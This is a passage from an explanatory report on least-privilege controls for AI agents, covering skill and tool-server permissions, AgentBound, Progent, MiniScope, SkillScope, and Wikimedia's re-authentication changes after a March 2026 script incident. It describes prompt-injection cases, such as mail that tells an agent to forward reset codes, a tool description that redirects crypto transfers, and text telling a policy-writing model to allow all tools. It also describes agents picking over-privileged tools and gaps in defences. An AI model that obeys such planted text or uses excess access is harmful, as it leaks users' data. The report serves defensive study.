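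The study also supports looking at combinations of rights. Reviewers could hardly read all 4,431 skills with an elevated capability, but 397 skills could both read credentials and connect to the network, which is enough to steal a password. Another group of 628 had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside, which is all that theft by prompt injection requires. Both groups are small enough to read by hand, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces examine them first.

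Skill developers rarely declare these capabilities. The skill format has an optional field for listing tools that the agent may use without asking, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header include it. Of those 770, 59 percent understate what the skill can do. Phone apps show the opposite pattern, and Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app cannot use a permission it has not requested, so a cautious developer requests too many. The field in a skill restricts nothing, so a developer loses nothing by leaving a capability out.

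The results come from a scanner built and run by Metano Labs, which employs several of the authors, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The company has not released the scans. When the researchers repeated 89 of them, 84 percent gave the same verdict. These weaknesses affect the exact counts more than the main result, since even if the number of flagged skills doubled from 338, hundreds of highly exposed skills would still have no threat verdict.

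A skill can also have high exposure without having excess permission. A skill that deploys websites needs a shell, a credential and a network connection, so it would score high even if it used each of them only as its user wished. The study measures how much a skill can reach and doesn't subtract what its tasks need. Wu and colleagues do consider need, but they count only the unneeded actions a skill performs, not the rights it never uses.

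The excess in the formula is larger than either study suggests, because on an ordinary developer's computer G is everything the account can do, for every skill. Even a skill in which SkillScope found nothing wrong can read the private keys, and an attacker who takes over the skill through an update or a planted instruction can use that access.

### When nobody knows what a task needs

The formula requires knowing N(t) before the task begins, but nobody knows it for an open-ended request such as finding out why a website is slow. The cause may lie in the code, the database or the hosting company's settings, and the agent can only learn which of these it needs to access by investigating. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not list every request a skill might receive, so they used the paths through its instructions and code as an approximation.

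Letting a model estimate what access a task needs is risky. On AuthBench, a benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it did not. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests which tools agents choose. Each scenario offers an agent three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and human reviewers discard scenarios in which the lower-privilege tools cannot do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can also influence the estimate, since a manipulated request may cover more access than the user intended.

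But an owner can remove much of the excess without knowing N(t) exactly. Let U be a set of rights broad enough for any plausible request to a component. N(t) lies inside U for all such requests, so removing G − U breaks none of those tasks. For questions about the calendar, U might contain the rights to read the calendar and the contacts. The owner can then remove the other ten of the agent's 12 rights in advance, including the right to publish code, and is left unsure only whether a given question requires the contacts.

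An agent can also start with few permissions and request more as the task requires them. Xu compared this approach with planning permissions for the whole task in advance, using 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables. In about 99 percent of the workflows, requesting permissions step by step led to a total grant as small as the one planned in advance. However, Google's tables list the permissions each operation accepts, and shell commands have no such list.

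The objection is therefore weak for narrow components, but much stronger for a general programming agent, where U may include most of what the developer can do. Any limit on such an agent will sometimes block legitimate work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends judging these limits by their false refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

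### When the needed right does the harm

An agent can also do harm with permissions that its task needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to read her new messages and answer a colleague's question. The task needs permission to read and send mail, and the agent has no other permissions, so the excess is zero. One of the new messages contains a planted instruction to forward the latest password-reset code to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it leaks the code using only the permissions its task needs.

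Defining rights more finely prevents this particular leak. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes limits at several levels, including which tools the agent sees, which arguments it may pass to them and how much data they return. If the right is "send mail to Anna" instead of "send mail", the message to the stranger falls outside N(t), and the mail server can refuse it. The Auth test in SkillScope works similarly, because it checks where the data goes.

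Finer rights do not prevent a leak when the attacker is a permitted recipient. If someone has taken over Anna's account, the agent may still read the mailbox and write to her, so no limit on recipients will keep the reset code out of the reply. Preventing that requires control over what happens to information after a program has read it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. One system of their time labelled every output file with the highest secrecy level of the data that went into it. Saltzer and Schroeder found such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete. NIST likewise treats information flow as a separate control from least privilege, AC-4.

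The objection is therefore correct, but it is a reason to add other controls rather than drop this one. The mail agent can leak the mailbox's contents but cannot publish code or delete files. If a person must confirm messages that contain passwords or codes, the planted instruction alone cannot send one.

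## Permissions for each skill, plugin and tool server

By default, a skill, plugin or tool server can usually do everything its user's account can do. To give one of these components fewer rights than the agent that loads it, the owner needs a program that checks the component's actions against a list of permitted actions and that the component cannot switch off. Researchers have built such programs for tool servers and for agents' tool calls. Skills are harder to restrict because they consist largely of text that the agent reads and follows.

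### From declaration to refusal

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to tool servers. Its example is an agent that uses two servers to write documentation for a software project. One server reads and writes files, and the other fetches web pages.

1. Each server comes with a permission manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs. The file server's manifest lists reading and writing files. The web server's manifest lists outgoing network connections.
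2. When the agent first runs, the user turns these kinds of access into specific rights. She lets the file server read the project folder and write to one README file, and she lets the web server contact one documentation site.
3. AgentBound starts each server in a container that holds only those files and can reach only that site. The operating system checks every attempt to open a file or a connection.
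4. Any other attempt fails. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest does not list, such as environment variables, AgentBound aborts the run.

The owner should also log refusals, because each one points to either an attack or a manifest that omits something the server needs.

If D is the set of rights the manifest covers and C the set the user approves, the component receives

G = D ∩ C.

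It therefore holds a right only if its developer declared it and its user agreed.

Developers may declare rights dishonestly. Badhe and Tiwari list skills that request more than their advertised task needs, skills that declare less than they use, and skills whose later versions request more. Enforcement solves only the problem of declaring too little. If a PDF skill's manifest leaves out network access, its script cannot connect, so the developer gains nothing by the omission. A skill that requests too much still receives the extra rights, so someone has to notice, for example, that a form-filling skill has no reason to read environment variables. For later versions, the software can compare the new manifest with the old one and ask the user again if it requests more rights.

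### Three places to check an action

The operating system can check files, processes and network connections. Its rules apply to every program in the container, whatever instruction started it, so a planted instruction cannot override them. But the rules cannot distinguish actions by their purpose. The mail agent from the previous section has to connect to the mail server, and a reply to Anna and a message to a stranger travel over the same connection.

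A check on tool calls can distinguish these two messages because it reads the tool's name and arguments, including the recipient. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, warns that common agent frameworks treat giving an agent a tool as authorising every use of it. In such a framework, an agent that is allowed to send mail can send any mail.

This check also doesn't cover what the tool's code does once it runs. The command that starts fill_form.py is the same whether or not the script also opens the private keys. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested such checks with live models and real tool servers and found two further limits. A check on each call cannot detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. Strict rules derived from one correct way of doing a task can also block other legitimate ways of doing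 it.

The third place is the credential. A credential broker is a program that holds the user's password or token and makes requests for the component without revealing the secret, so the component cannot steal the token and use it from another machine. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons. This is fully true when the agent has no access to the credential in any form. With a broker, the agent can still ask for a harmful action, and the broker becomes a confused deputy if it complies.

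How finely a broker can restrict requests depends partly on the service. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without having her password. The program receives a token with scopes, which name the operations it allows. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, not the details of the user's task. A token with the scope for sending mail allows any message to anyone, and the service cannot tell the message the user wanted from one an attacker planted.

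The table applies the three checks to the PDF skill and the mail agent.

| Harmful action | Operating system | Tool call | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PDF script reads private keys | Stops it if the container lacks the keys | Misses it | Stops it if only the broker holds the keys |
| The script sends the tax form to its author | Stops it if the network is closed | Misses it | Misses it |
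| The agent follows a planted instruction to mail a stranger | Misses it | Stops it if a rule lists the permitted recipients | Misses it if the token allows any recipient |
| The agent mails a password to a permitted recipient | Misses it | Misses it unless a rule also limits the text | Misses it |

An owner who installs skills with scripts therefore needs at least the operating system check and the tool call check.

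### AgentBound's containers for tool servers

AgentBound's manifests use a fixed set of permissions covering files, environment variables, commands, network connections, devices such as cameras, and a few other resources, such as the clipboard. Bühler and colleagues want each server's developer to supply the manifest. Existing servers had none, so the researchers used language models to draft them. For each server, one model read the code and documentation and wrote five drafts, which a stronger model merged.

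They did this for 296 of the most popular tool servers. About 83 percent needed outgoing network access and 74 percent needed to read files, so at least 57 percent needed both. A server with both permissions can steal a file. A manifest alone restricts such a server very little, so most of the protection comes from the second step, when the user names the folder and the address the server can access.

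The paper's headline figure of 80.9 percent accuracy for the drafts is based on few answers. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, of whom 17 accepted them, 4 rejected them, 4 were still discussing them and 71 did not reply. In a second, more informative test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries. Many of these entries were easy, since few servers need a camera or a microphone. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were rights that the draft left out. These omissions are inconvenient but safe, because the server fails at some task until someone adds the right.

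To test AgentBound, the researchers wrote a tool server that steals the private key a user needs to log in to other machines. Without AgentBound, the theft succeeded. When AgentBound blocked the server's network access, the server read the key but could not send it. With file restrictions, it could not read the key.

In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped the attacks of 8 servers and missed those of 5. The remaining server combined several attacks, and AgentBound stopped only some of them. It stopped a Google Maps server that secretly switched to a different address, because the container allowed connections only to Google's address. It missed a server for telling the time whose tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The agent made the transfer through a legitimate wallet tool, and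 only the recipient was wrong.

Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevents every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the policy. That is nearly true by definition. The count of 8 out of 14 is a better guide to what a user could expect, although the sample is small and the researchers wrote or checked all the manifests by hand.

The added delay is small. Servers took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks fail because a manifest or a user's choice is too narrow. Such failures could matter more to users than the delay.

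The container also has gaps. It downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so a malicious installation script might send out whatever the container already holds. The firewall then permits traffic by IP address. Many websites can share one address, so a server might reach sites that the user never approved. AgentBound's detailed checks cover only files, environment variables and the network. For a camera or microphone, the container can only give the server full access or none.

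### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls instead of processes. A policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. After a refusal, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

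A language model writes the rules for each task, such as carrying out the to-do list in a certain email, and revises them as the agent learns more.

1. The policy allows only a search for that email, since nothing else is known about the task.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message.
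3. Once the agent has looked up the name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails. The agent then posts the summary.

Progent treats an update that adds rights differently from one that removes them. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

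A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other update needs approval. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, makes this comparison for all possible arguments, so a planted instruction cannot influence the result. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. In AgentDojo, an agent handles banking, messages, travel and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. In the Agent Security Bench, which has ten scenarios, it reduced the share from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, Progent approved every update to the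 rules automatically, to imitate a careless user.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded in the Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped these attacks too, but only because the researchers knew which tools to trust.

The size of the benefit depends on the agent's model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, only 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5 percent succeeded with Progent. The relative reduction is still more than 90 percent, but for an agent that already resists most attacks, the attack rate drops by fewer percentage points than the GPT-4o figures suggest.

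Progent needs extra model calls to write the first policy, to decide after each tool call whether the policy might need an update, and to write any update. Shi and colleagues report the number of approvals but not the delay these calls add. Only 6 percent of updates added rights, so a user who reviews just those updates would see few requests.

Progent does not cover the theft by the PDF script, because the script opens the keys without making a tool call. Progent's proxy version, which needs no changes to the agent, also misses calls to the agent's built-in tools if those calls do not pass through it. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the agent's code.

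### MiniScope's permission groups

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on tool calls with a credential broker, without anyone having to write a policy. It takes its permission groups from the OAuth scopes that services already publish, and ranks groups with more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, an optimisation program finds the smallest set of groups that covers the plan's tools. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any group she has not already granted. It holds her credentials and forwards only the calls within the approved groups.

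The agent writes the plan, and MiniScope does not assume that the agent is trustworthy. If a planted instruction adds a step to delete all emails, MiniScope correctly computes the smallest set of permissions for deleting emails, and the user has to notice the request. If she approved those permissions last week for a legitimate task and the approval still applies, she may not see a request. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope does not prevent harmful calls within an approved scope. They accept this in exchange for asking the user less often.

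Xu notes that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether a task has only one smallest set of permissions, although many tasks have several. In the BigQuery example, a program that rates a permission as more sensitive when it covers more tools would choose the narrower permission, which allows writing, even if the owner fears damage to her data.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and measured permissions, running time and the user's effort. They did not measure how often attacks succeeded with and without MiniScope, so its results cannot be compared directly with Progent's. MiniScope made the agent at most 7 percent slower. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm permissions ranged from 18 to 60 percent, depending on their habits. At the upper end, some people might begin to approve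 requests without reading them. The researchers also used the optimisation program to examine real connectors, which link an assistant to a service, and found six cases of excess permission.

### Skills inside the agent's context

The operating system can restrict a tool server without restricting the agent, because the server is a separate process. The same is true of a skill's script once it runs, but not of SKILL.md. After the agent reads that file, the third-party instructions are in the same context as the user's request, and the agent itself makes any calls that follow from them. A program that checks a call to open a file cannot determine whether the call came from the user's request, the agent's own plan or SKILL.md, so it cannot apply separate permissions to the skill's instructions.

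One way to limit a skill's permissions is to run it in a separate session with fewer tools and pass only the result back to the main agent. Another is to reduce the whole agent's permissions while the skill is loaded. With a calendar skill, for example, the agent would lose access to mail, files and publishing. The restriction would have to last until the skill's text leaves the context, because the text could contain instructions for the agent to follow once its permissions return.

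A third way is to compare every action with the user's task, as Progent does, regardless of which text led to the action. If the task is to fill in one form, a call to read the private keys fails whether it resulted from SKILL.md, the form or the model's own mistake. The PDF skill would still need a container for its script.

SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, instead rewrites the skill itself. After confirming that an action exceeds what some requests call for, it compares those requests with ones that do call for the action, derives a condition from the difference, and writes that condition into SKILL.md. The rewritten deep-work skill, for example, would send its report to Telegram only if the user asks. If the action is in a script, SkillScope splits the script into parts for different tasks and adds instructions to SKILL.md on which part the agent should run. The researchers avoided fixed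 conditions in the code because users can word the same request in many ways.

They tested this on the 95 over-privileged skills that SkillScope had found in its hand-labelled test. Before the rewriting, the skills performed unneeded actions in 472 combinations of action and task. Afterwards, 54 remained, a reduction of 89 percent, and 13 skills still performed at least one such action. The rewritten skills also worked in four commercial programming agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, where between 27 and 38 of the original 279 unneeded actions remained.

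All 249 legitimate tasks still succeeded. When the researchers instead deleted the unneeded actions, only 144 succeeded, because other tasks required those actions. This is good evidence for conditions that depend on the task, but SkillScope appears to have generated the 249 tasks itself, and users may phrase their requests in ways that its conditions do not cover.

The analysis and rewriting used about 47,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per skill. A marketplace would have to do this work only once for each version.

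SkillScope's conditions are much weaker than AgentBound's container because they are instructions to a language model. Wu and colleagues report that agents sometimes overlooked a condition when the surrounding text was complex. An instruction planted in a web page could also make the agent ignore a condition. The test measured how often skills performed their own unneeded actions, not how often an attacker succeeded, so the 89 percent reduction cannot be compared with Progent's figures. The method is better suited to skills that honest developers wrote carelessly than to skills written to do harm.

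### What agent products enforce by default

Bühler and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the application. A user's protections therefore depend on the product.

Zhu and colleagues described how several products handled permissions in December 2025. When a user connected their own tool server to Claude, the application showed each call with its arguments and asked for permission. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, automatically ran actions it classed as low-risk and asked about riskier ones, such as network access. Connectors that linked ChatGPT or Claude to Gmail or Slack asked once for a fixed set of permissions and did not ask again for later calls. Developers who built an agent with their own tools had to configure each application's permissions themselves. Companies change these settings often, so these details may be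 out of date.

Anthropic's documentation shows how much the default can vary within one company. The PDF skill had the developer's full rights in Claude Code, but through Anthropic's API it would run in a closed container. The operating system enforces the container's limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgement. But the limits apply to the whole environment, so a skill that needs one file shares the container with skills that need others.

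Frameworks for building agents leave even more to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but they do not check whether each call is authorised, given its actual arguments. A developer who gives an agent a payment tool must add checks on amounts and recipients.

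These defaults restrict the whole agent, or everything in one environment, rather than each skill, plugin or tool server. A user who approves network access for Codex approves it for the agent, whether her own request or a third-party skill made the agent ask. None of the documented defaults gives each tool server its own list of permitted files and addresses, as AgentBound does.

### Letting a model write the policy

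Few people would write a policy for every skill and every task, so most of these systems use a language model for at least part of the work. In tests, models wrote useful policies but did not reliably grant only the permissions needed. GPT-4o's initial policies for Progent, without later updates, reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. But when Zhu and colleagues had models choose the smallest sufficient set of OAuth permissions, proprietary models scored only 70 to 83 percent for optimality and open models 20 to 34 percent. A policy with some excess permissions can still block many attacks, because a planted instruction often needs a tool unrelated to the user's task.

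The greater risk is that hostile text reaches the model while it writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects to Progent on the grounds that tool results containing an attacker's instructions may cause an update to loosen the rules. The version of Progent with the solver can still make such an update, but only with approval. The solver cannot tell whether an added right is legitimate. In the to-do example, the honest request to post on Slack and the planted request to forward the inbox both arrived by email, and both required new rights. A user who refuses all additions blocks the attack but also loses the summary.

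Shi and colleagues also tested attacks on the model that writes the rules. They planted text telling it to allow all tools or asking it to permit those the attack needed, and used an automated program to search for further wordings. Even when every update was approved automatically, these attacks succeeded only marginally more often than ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one model and one research team's attacks. When a person reviewed every addition, no attack succeeded in the main AgentDojo test. However, the researchers assumed that this person would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject an attacker's address, and real users may be less careful.

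These tests leave out a weakness that third-party components create. Progent's first policy is supposed to rest only on trusted text, namely the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. But whoever writes a third-party tool server also writes its tool descriptions, as in the WhatsApp attack. A malicious description could contain an instruction to include a dangerous tool in the first policy, and the solver would have no earlier policy to compare it with. AgentBound has the same weakness when a model drafts its manifests, since the model reads the server's own code and documentation, which might contain an instruction to declare more rights. Bühler and colleagues tested manifests drafted for servers whose original versions were harmless, so their results do not show how well drafting works when the server is hostile.

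The owner can limit the damage by writing a few fixed rules by hand. Progent applies these rules first, and model-written policies cannot override their prohibitions. The owner can forbid publishing code or reading the folder with private keys without knowing what each task needs, and the prohibition holds even if an attacker controls everything the model reads. These rules apply only to calls that pass through Progent, so the owner should also keep the keys out of containers that run third-party scripts.

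## Separate accounts, temporary rights and permission prompts

A fixed rule against an agent publishing code suits an owner who never wants it to publish. Other owners occasionally need a dangerous right, but it stays available even when they aren't using it. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Editing user JS/CSS pages of another user should require elevated security*, an interface administrator wrote that they need the role's rights less than 1 percent of the time, yet every script they use has those rights all the time. The author of any of these scripts could change it and immediately start blocking users or deleting pages.

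An owner can restrict access to such a right by putting it in a separate account, by granting it only for short periods, or by having the software prompt for permission before each use.

### A second account for dangerous work

One person can use an ordinary account for daily work and for testing other people's scripts, and a separate administrative account for the few changes that need its rights. A hostile script in the ordinary account gains nothing by waiting, because that account never receives the dangerous right. In March 2026, the Wikimedia employee instead tested strangers' scripts from a staff account. According to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, the scripts included three files from "vanished" users of the Japanese Wikipedia, people who had given up their accounts.

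Using two accounts is tiresome. One English Wikipedia administrator, who also holds other sensitive roles, has an unprivileged account for use on phones and in public places, but considers it unreasonable to expect everyone to switch accounts all the time.

A volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator proposed a stricter arrangement in which regular accounts would lose the right to edit sitewide scripts. A second account would have the right but always run in safe mode, so no user script could run with that right. Another participant objected that editors cannot test their changes in safe mode. They could instead test a draft on a personal page of their regular account and copy the finished code over with the second account. This takes longer but keeps untested code away from the second account.

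Safe mode protects the account only if a script cannot switch it on or off. One maintainer considered letting people edit sitewide scripts without logging in again while safe mode was on, but then noticed that a malicious script already running in an open tab could turn the preference on and make its edit. The maintainer suggested having the preference take effect only after a delay, with a notice to the user, or only from the next login.

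Two accounts on one computer need similar care. If the developer who installed the PDF skill keeps both passwords in files that her programs can read, the malicious script can steal them. She needs a separate operating system login or a separate machine for the administrative work.

### An account for the agent

When an agent works under its user's account, the logs don't distinguish its actions from hers, and she cannot withdraw its rights without withdrawing her own. If she creates a GitHub account for the agent and lets it change one project, a token stolen from that account gives access only to that project. The logs show which changes the agent made, and she can disable its account while she keeps working.

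When several people use the same agent, its own account can create a new problem. The company agent that pasted the salary table into a summary could open a file that the employee could not. Giving it an account of its own would not help if that account could also open the file. The file server has to know both the agent and the person it is acting for. If A is the set of rights the agent's account holds and P the set that person holds, the server should allow only

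A ∩ P.

The salary file is in A but not in the employee's P, so the server refuses access. When the head of personnel asks for a report, the file is in both sets, so the server allows access, and a planted instruction could still misuse her request.

A separate account protects the user from the agent better than it protects one skill from another, because all the skills an agent loads share the agent's account. Somebody also has to record what each agent account is for and delete the account when the project ends, or it remains a working login that nobody monitors.

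### Scope and lifetime of tokens

A user can also create credentials that have fewer rights than their account. In MediaWiki, a user can create a bot password for a program and select the rights the program may use. One volunteer uses such a password with Wikiploy, their tool for installing scripts on wikis, so Wikiploy has only the rights they selected.

The protection depends on how carefully people choose which boxes to tick. A developer on Phabricator suspected that many people tick all of them without reading, which gives the program every permission the user could grant. The developer suggested making the screen clearer and asking interface editors to review their existing bot passwords.

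A limited token can also outlast the break-in that produced it. According to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, an attacker who controls an account for ten minutes without learning its password could create an OAuth credential and keep permanent access. The proposed remedy is to require re-authentication before anyone creates such a credential.

Expiry also limits the damage from theft. If a stolen token expires after an hour, the thief can use it for at most an hour, unless he can also renew it. Many services issue a second, longer-lived token for renewals, so a script that can read both gains about as much access as a permanent token would give it. An owner should keep the renewal token in a credential broker and put at most the short-lived token in the agent's environment.

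The NSA pointed out that the Model Context Protocol's core specification does not require bearer tokens to expire, so how long a token lasts depends on the service that issues it. The protocol's authorization rules, as revised in 2025, restrict where a token works. A client must name the tool server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. A malicious server therefore can't use a token issued for it at another server that follows the rules.

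These rules apply to servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that the agent starts on the user's own computer normally takes its credentials from environment variables or similar local sources, so its access depends on what the user has stored there.

### Unlocking a right for a short time

With re-authentication, a user keeps one account but has to prove their identity again before a sensitive action. An administrator on Phabricator compared it to sudo, the command with which people on a server confirm their identity before running something with higher privileges. MediaWiki long had this mechanism for actions such as changing a password. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, it stores the time of the last login or re-authentication and allows the action if

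now − last login < W,

where W is the length of the unlocked period.

After the March incident, the Wikimedia Foundation extended the re-authentication check to sitewide scripts through code in a private settings file, and on 15 April 2026 it moved the check into public code. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Move site JS reauth code out into WikimediaCustomizations*, the server refuses if a script in a browser tries to edit a sitewide page and the user hasn't recently re-authenticated. If the user then re-authenticates in another tab, the script's next attempt succeeds. A program that uses a bot password or OAuth always passes the check, because it has no way to re-authenticate.

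If an administrator works for eight hours and unlocks the right once for 15 minutes, scripts can use it for about 3 percent of that time instead of all of it. With a one-hour period, the share is 12.5 percent. Editors reported both 15-minute and one-hour periods after the change.

The benefit is smallest for the people who use their rights most. Stewards may assign rights on Wikimedia wikis every day, and they can do so on all of them. A developer pointed out in Wikimedia Phabricator's *User right changes should require elevated security* that an unlocked period long enough to cover most of their working time offers no real protection. A shorter period would interrupt them more often.

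The limit also does little to restrict the damage a script can do once the right is open. One volunteer estimated that a script could make roughly 1,000 edits in 15 minutes. Others therefore discussed limiting the rate of edits. Ordinary users may already make 90 edits a minute, and administrators and staff have no limit, so the existing rules would not have slowed the edits during the incident, which a volunteer counted at up to 35 a minute. A much lower limit would hinder volunteers who undo bot errors or large batches of edits made without consensus, which can require more than one edit a second. One participant suggested a control page where experienced users could unlock higher rates for a limited time.

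### When a mild action unlocks a dangerous one

MediaWiki's single timer is a flaw because re-authenticating for one protected action unlocks all the others. If a user has to re-authenticate before editing their personal script and unknowingly saves malicious code there, the code starts running when it can do the most harm, while password changes and other protected actions are unlocked.

The remedy is a separate timer for each type of action. Action a is allowed only if

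now − last re-authentication for a < Wₐ.

If each type of protected action has its own timer, re-authenticating to edit a personal script unlocks nothing else. A developer on Wikimedia Phabricator gave further reasons for this design. An ordinary login would no longer unlock every protected action for a period, because it belongs to no protected type. Less sensitive actions could stay unlocked for longer. Some protected actions also appear in public logs, so with a single timer, an attacker could watch the logs to learn when an account is unlocked and then use it for something else.

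In MediaWiki's current code, *ElevatedSecurityAuthenticationRequest.php* ties each re-authentication request to one user and one security level. The request expires if the user does not begin the login within 300 seconds. The remedy is complete only if the right that the login unlocks is tied to the same level.

When a person is likely to take only one sensitive action, software can check their identity for that action alone, without unlocking the session for a period. The developers of Phabricator, the software behind Wikimedia's bug tracker, made this distinction in *Allow applications to require a High Security token without doing a session*. Unlocking the session briefly makes sense when someone is managing their email addresses, because they often add one, make it the main address and remove another. With a check for a single action, a script that waits for the person to pass it has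 no unlocked session to use afterwards.

Either design fails if the server records a proof that the user never gave. In a 2025 flaw reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, for example, MediaWiki counted automatic account creation as a login for re-authentication purposes.

### Two hundred logins for two hundred wikis

The stopgap also hindered security work. One maintainer regularly repairs faulty code that wikis have copied from one another, sometimes making the same correction on 200 sites, which after the change required 200 logins. Each login required unlocking a password manager, entering the password, unlocking a phone, opening an app and copying a code, and by the next wiki the phone or password manager had often locked again. Even at 30 seconds each, the logins would take 100 minutes, so the maintainer would have to log in to the first wikis again to check the work. On the day of the comment,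 the maintainer had found such a security problem and given up on fixing it.

A single login that unlocked the right on all wikis would solve this, but it would also let an attacker use the weakest wiki to attack the others. A developer pointed out that malicious code is much easier to plant unnoticed on the Karekare Wikipedia, which has one administrator and two active users, than on the English Wikipedia, which has about a thousand administrators and 300,000 active users. The developer therefore wanted unlocking several wikis at once to be a deliberate choice, clearly distinct from unlocking one.

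The maintainer also proposed exempting bot passwords. The account would still need the right to edit sitewide scripts, and its owner would have to grant that right explicitly when creating the bot password. Bot passwords work only through MediaWiki's programming interface, where scripts from wiki pages do not run. The stopgap includes this exemption, which also lets volunteers keep using automated systems to install their tools. A tool maintainer on the French Wiktionary had warned that requiring a second proof of identity for every edit might make this work impossible.

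The exemption has a small gap. A MediaWiki test page lets people log in with a bot password in their browser, alongside their ordinary session. A malicious script in that browser could then make edits with the bot password. The developer who described this considered it too rare to worry about.

Exempting a token from re-authentication is much riskier for AI agents. A bot password is fairly safe in a program that runs only its owner's code, but an agent that loads community skills also runs strangers' code, and a malicious skill can use the agent's exempt token at any time. The owner should give such a token to a fixed program that makes one kind of change, and let the agent submit its changes to that program for approval.

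### What re-authentication would have changed in March 2026

The employee meant to load the scripts, so a login prompt on the personal page would probably not have stopped them. A volunteer made this point on Phabricator and blamed procedures and training instead.

If MediaWiki had required re-authentication only for sitewide scripts, and the employee had not logged in recently, the server would have refused the malicious change to Meta-Wiki's sitewide script. Also requiring it for the personal page, under a single timer, would have made things worse, because the employee would have unlocked the sitewide script just before the malicious code ran. With separate timers, the sitewide script would have stayed locked unless the employee had also unlocked it for another purpose.

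Even if the malicious change had got through, re-authentication would probably have kept visitors' accounts from restoring the code after someone removed it, and the Foundation might not have needed to block editing on all wikis.

Requiring re-authentication to edit sitewide scripts would not have stopped the staff account from deleting pages or posting messages, nor would it have protected personal scripts. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Editing your own JS/CSS pages should maybe require elevated security* proposes a check for these too, partly because an attacker who controls an account on Meta-Wiki can use its global.js page to reach all the other wikis. But some popular tools, such as Twinkle, store their settings on script pages, so users might have to log in again to change a preference.

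### A password or a passkey

Editors also disagree about how users should have to prove their identity. One participant in the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion *All security-sensitive MediaWiki functionality should require elevated security* argued that a password is enough, because user scripts do not run on the login page and so cannot read a password typed there. The participant thought that also requiring a code from a phone would add more trouble than protection.

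Others replied that a malicious script can draw a fake login form on an ordinary wiki page. A password manager would offer to fill it in, because the page really is on Wikipedia, and the attacker could then reuse the password. A passkey, a cryptographic key kept on a device or in a password manager, prevents this because each response it generates is valid for only one challenge from one site. The user confirms with a fingerprint, a PIN or the touch of a button.

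Passkeys are the better choice for powerful accounts because they are safer and, for most people, quicker than a password plus a code. But they don't suit everyone. One volunteer has several computers and phones, and another described an editor who lives on a disability pension of $160 a month and could hardly afford special hardware. Storing passkeys in ordinary software would remove most of the cost. Foundation staff expected to start with powerful staff accounts and work out the difficulties there first.

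A touch proves that somebody is present, but they may not understand what they are approving. Staff acknowledged that a script might mislead a user about why they need to press the button, and said that preventing this would take further work.

### What a permission prompt can protect

A permission prompt covers one action at a time. Before an agent sends a message or runs a command, its software shows the action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. The user usually does not have to prove their identity, so the protection depends on the user recognising a bad request.

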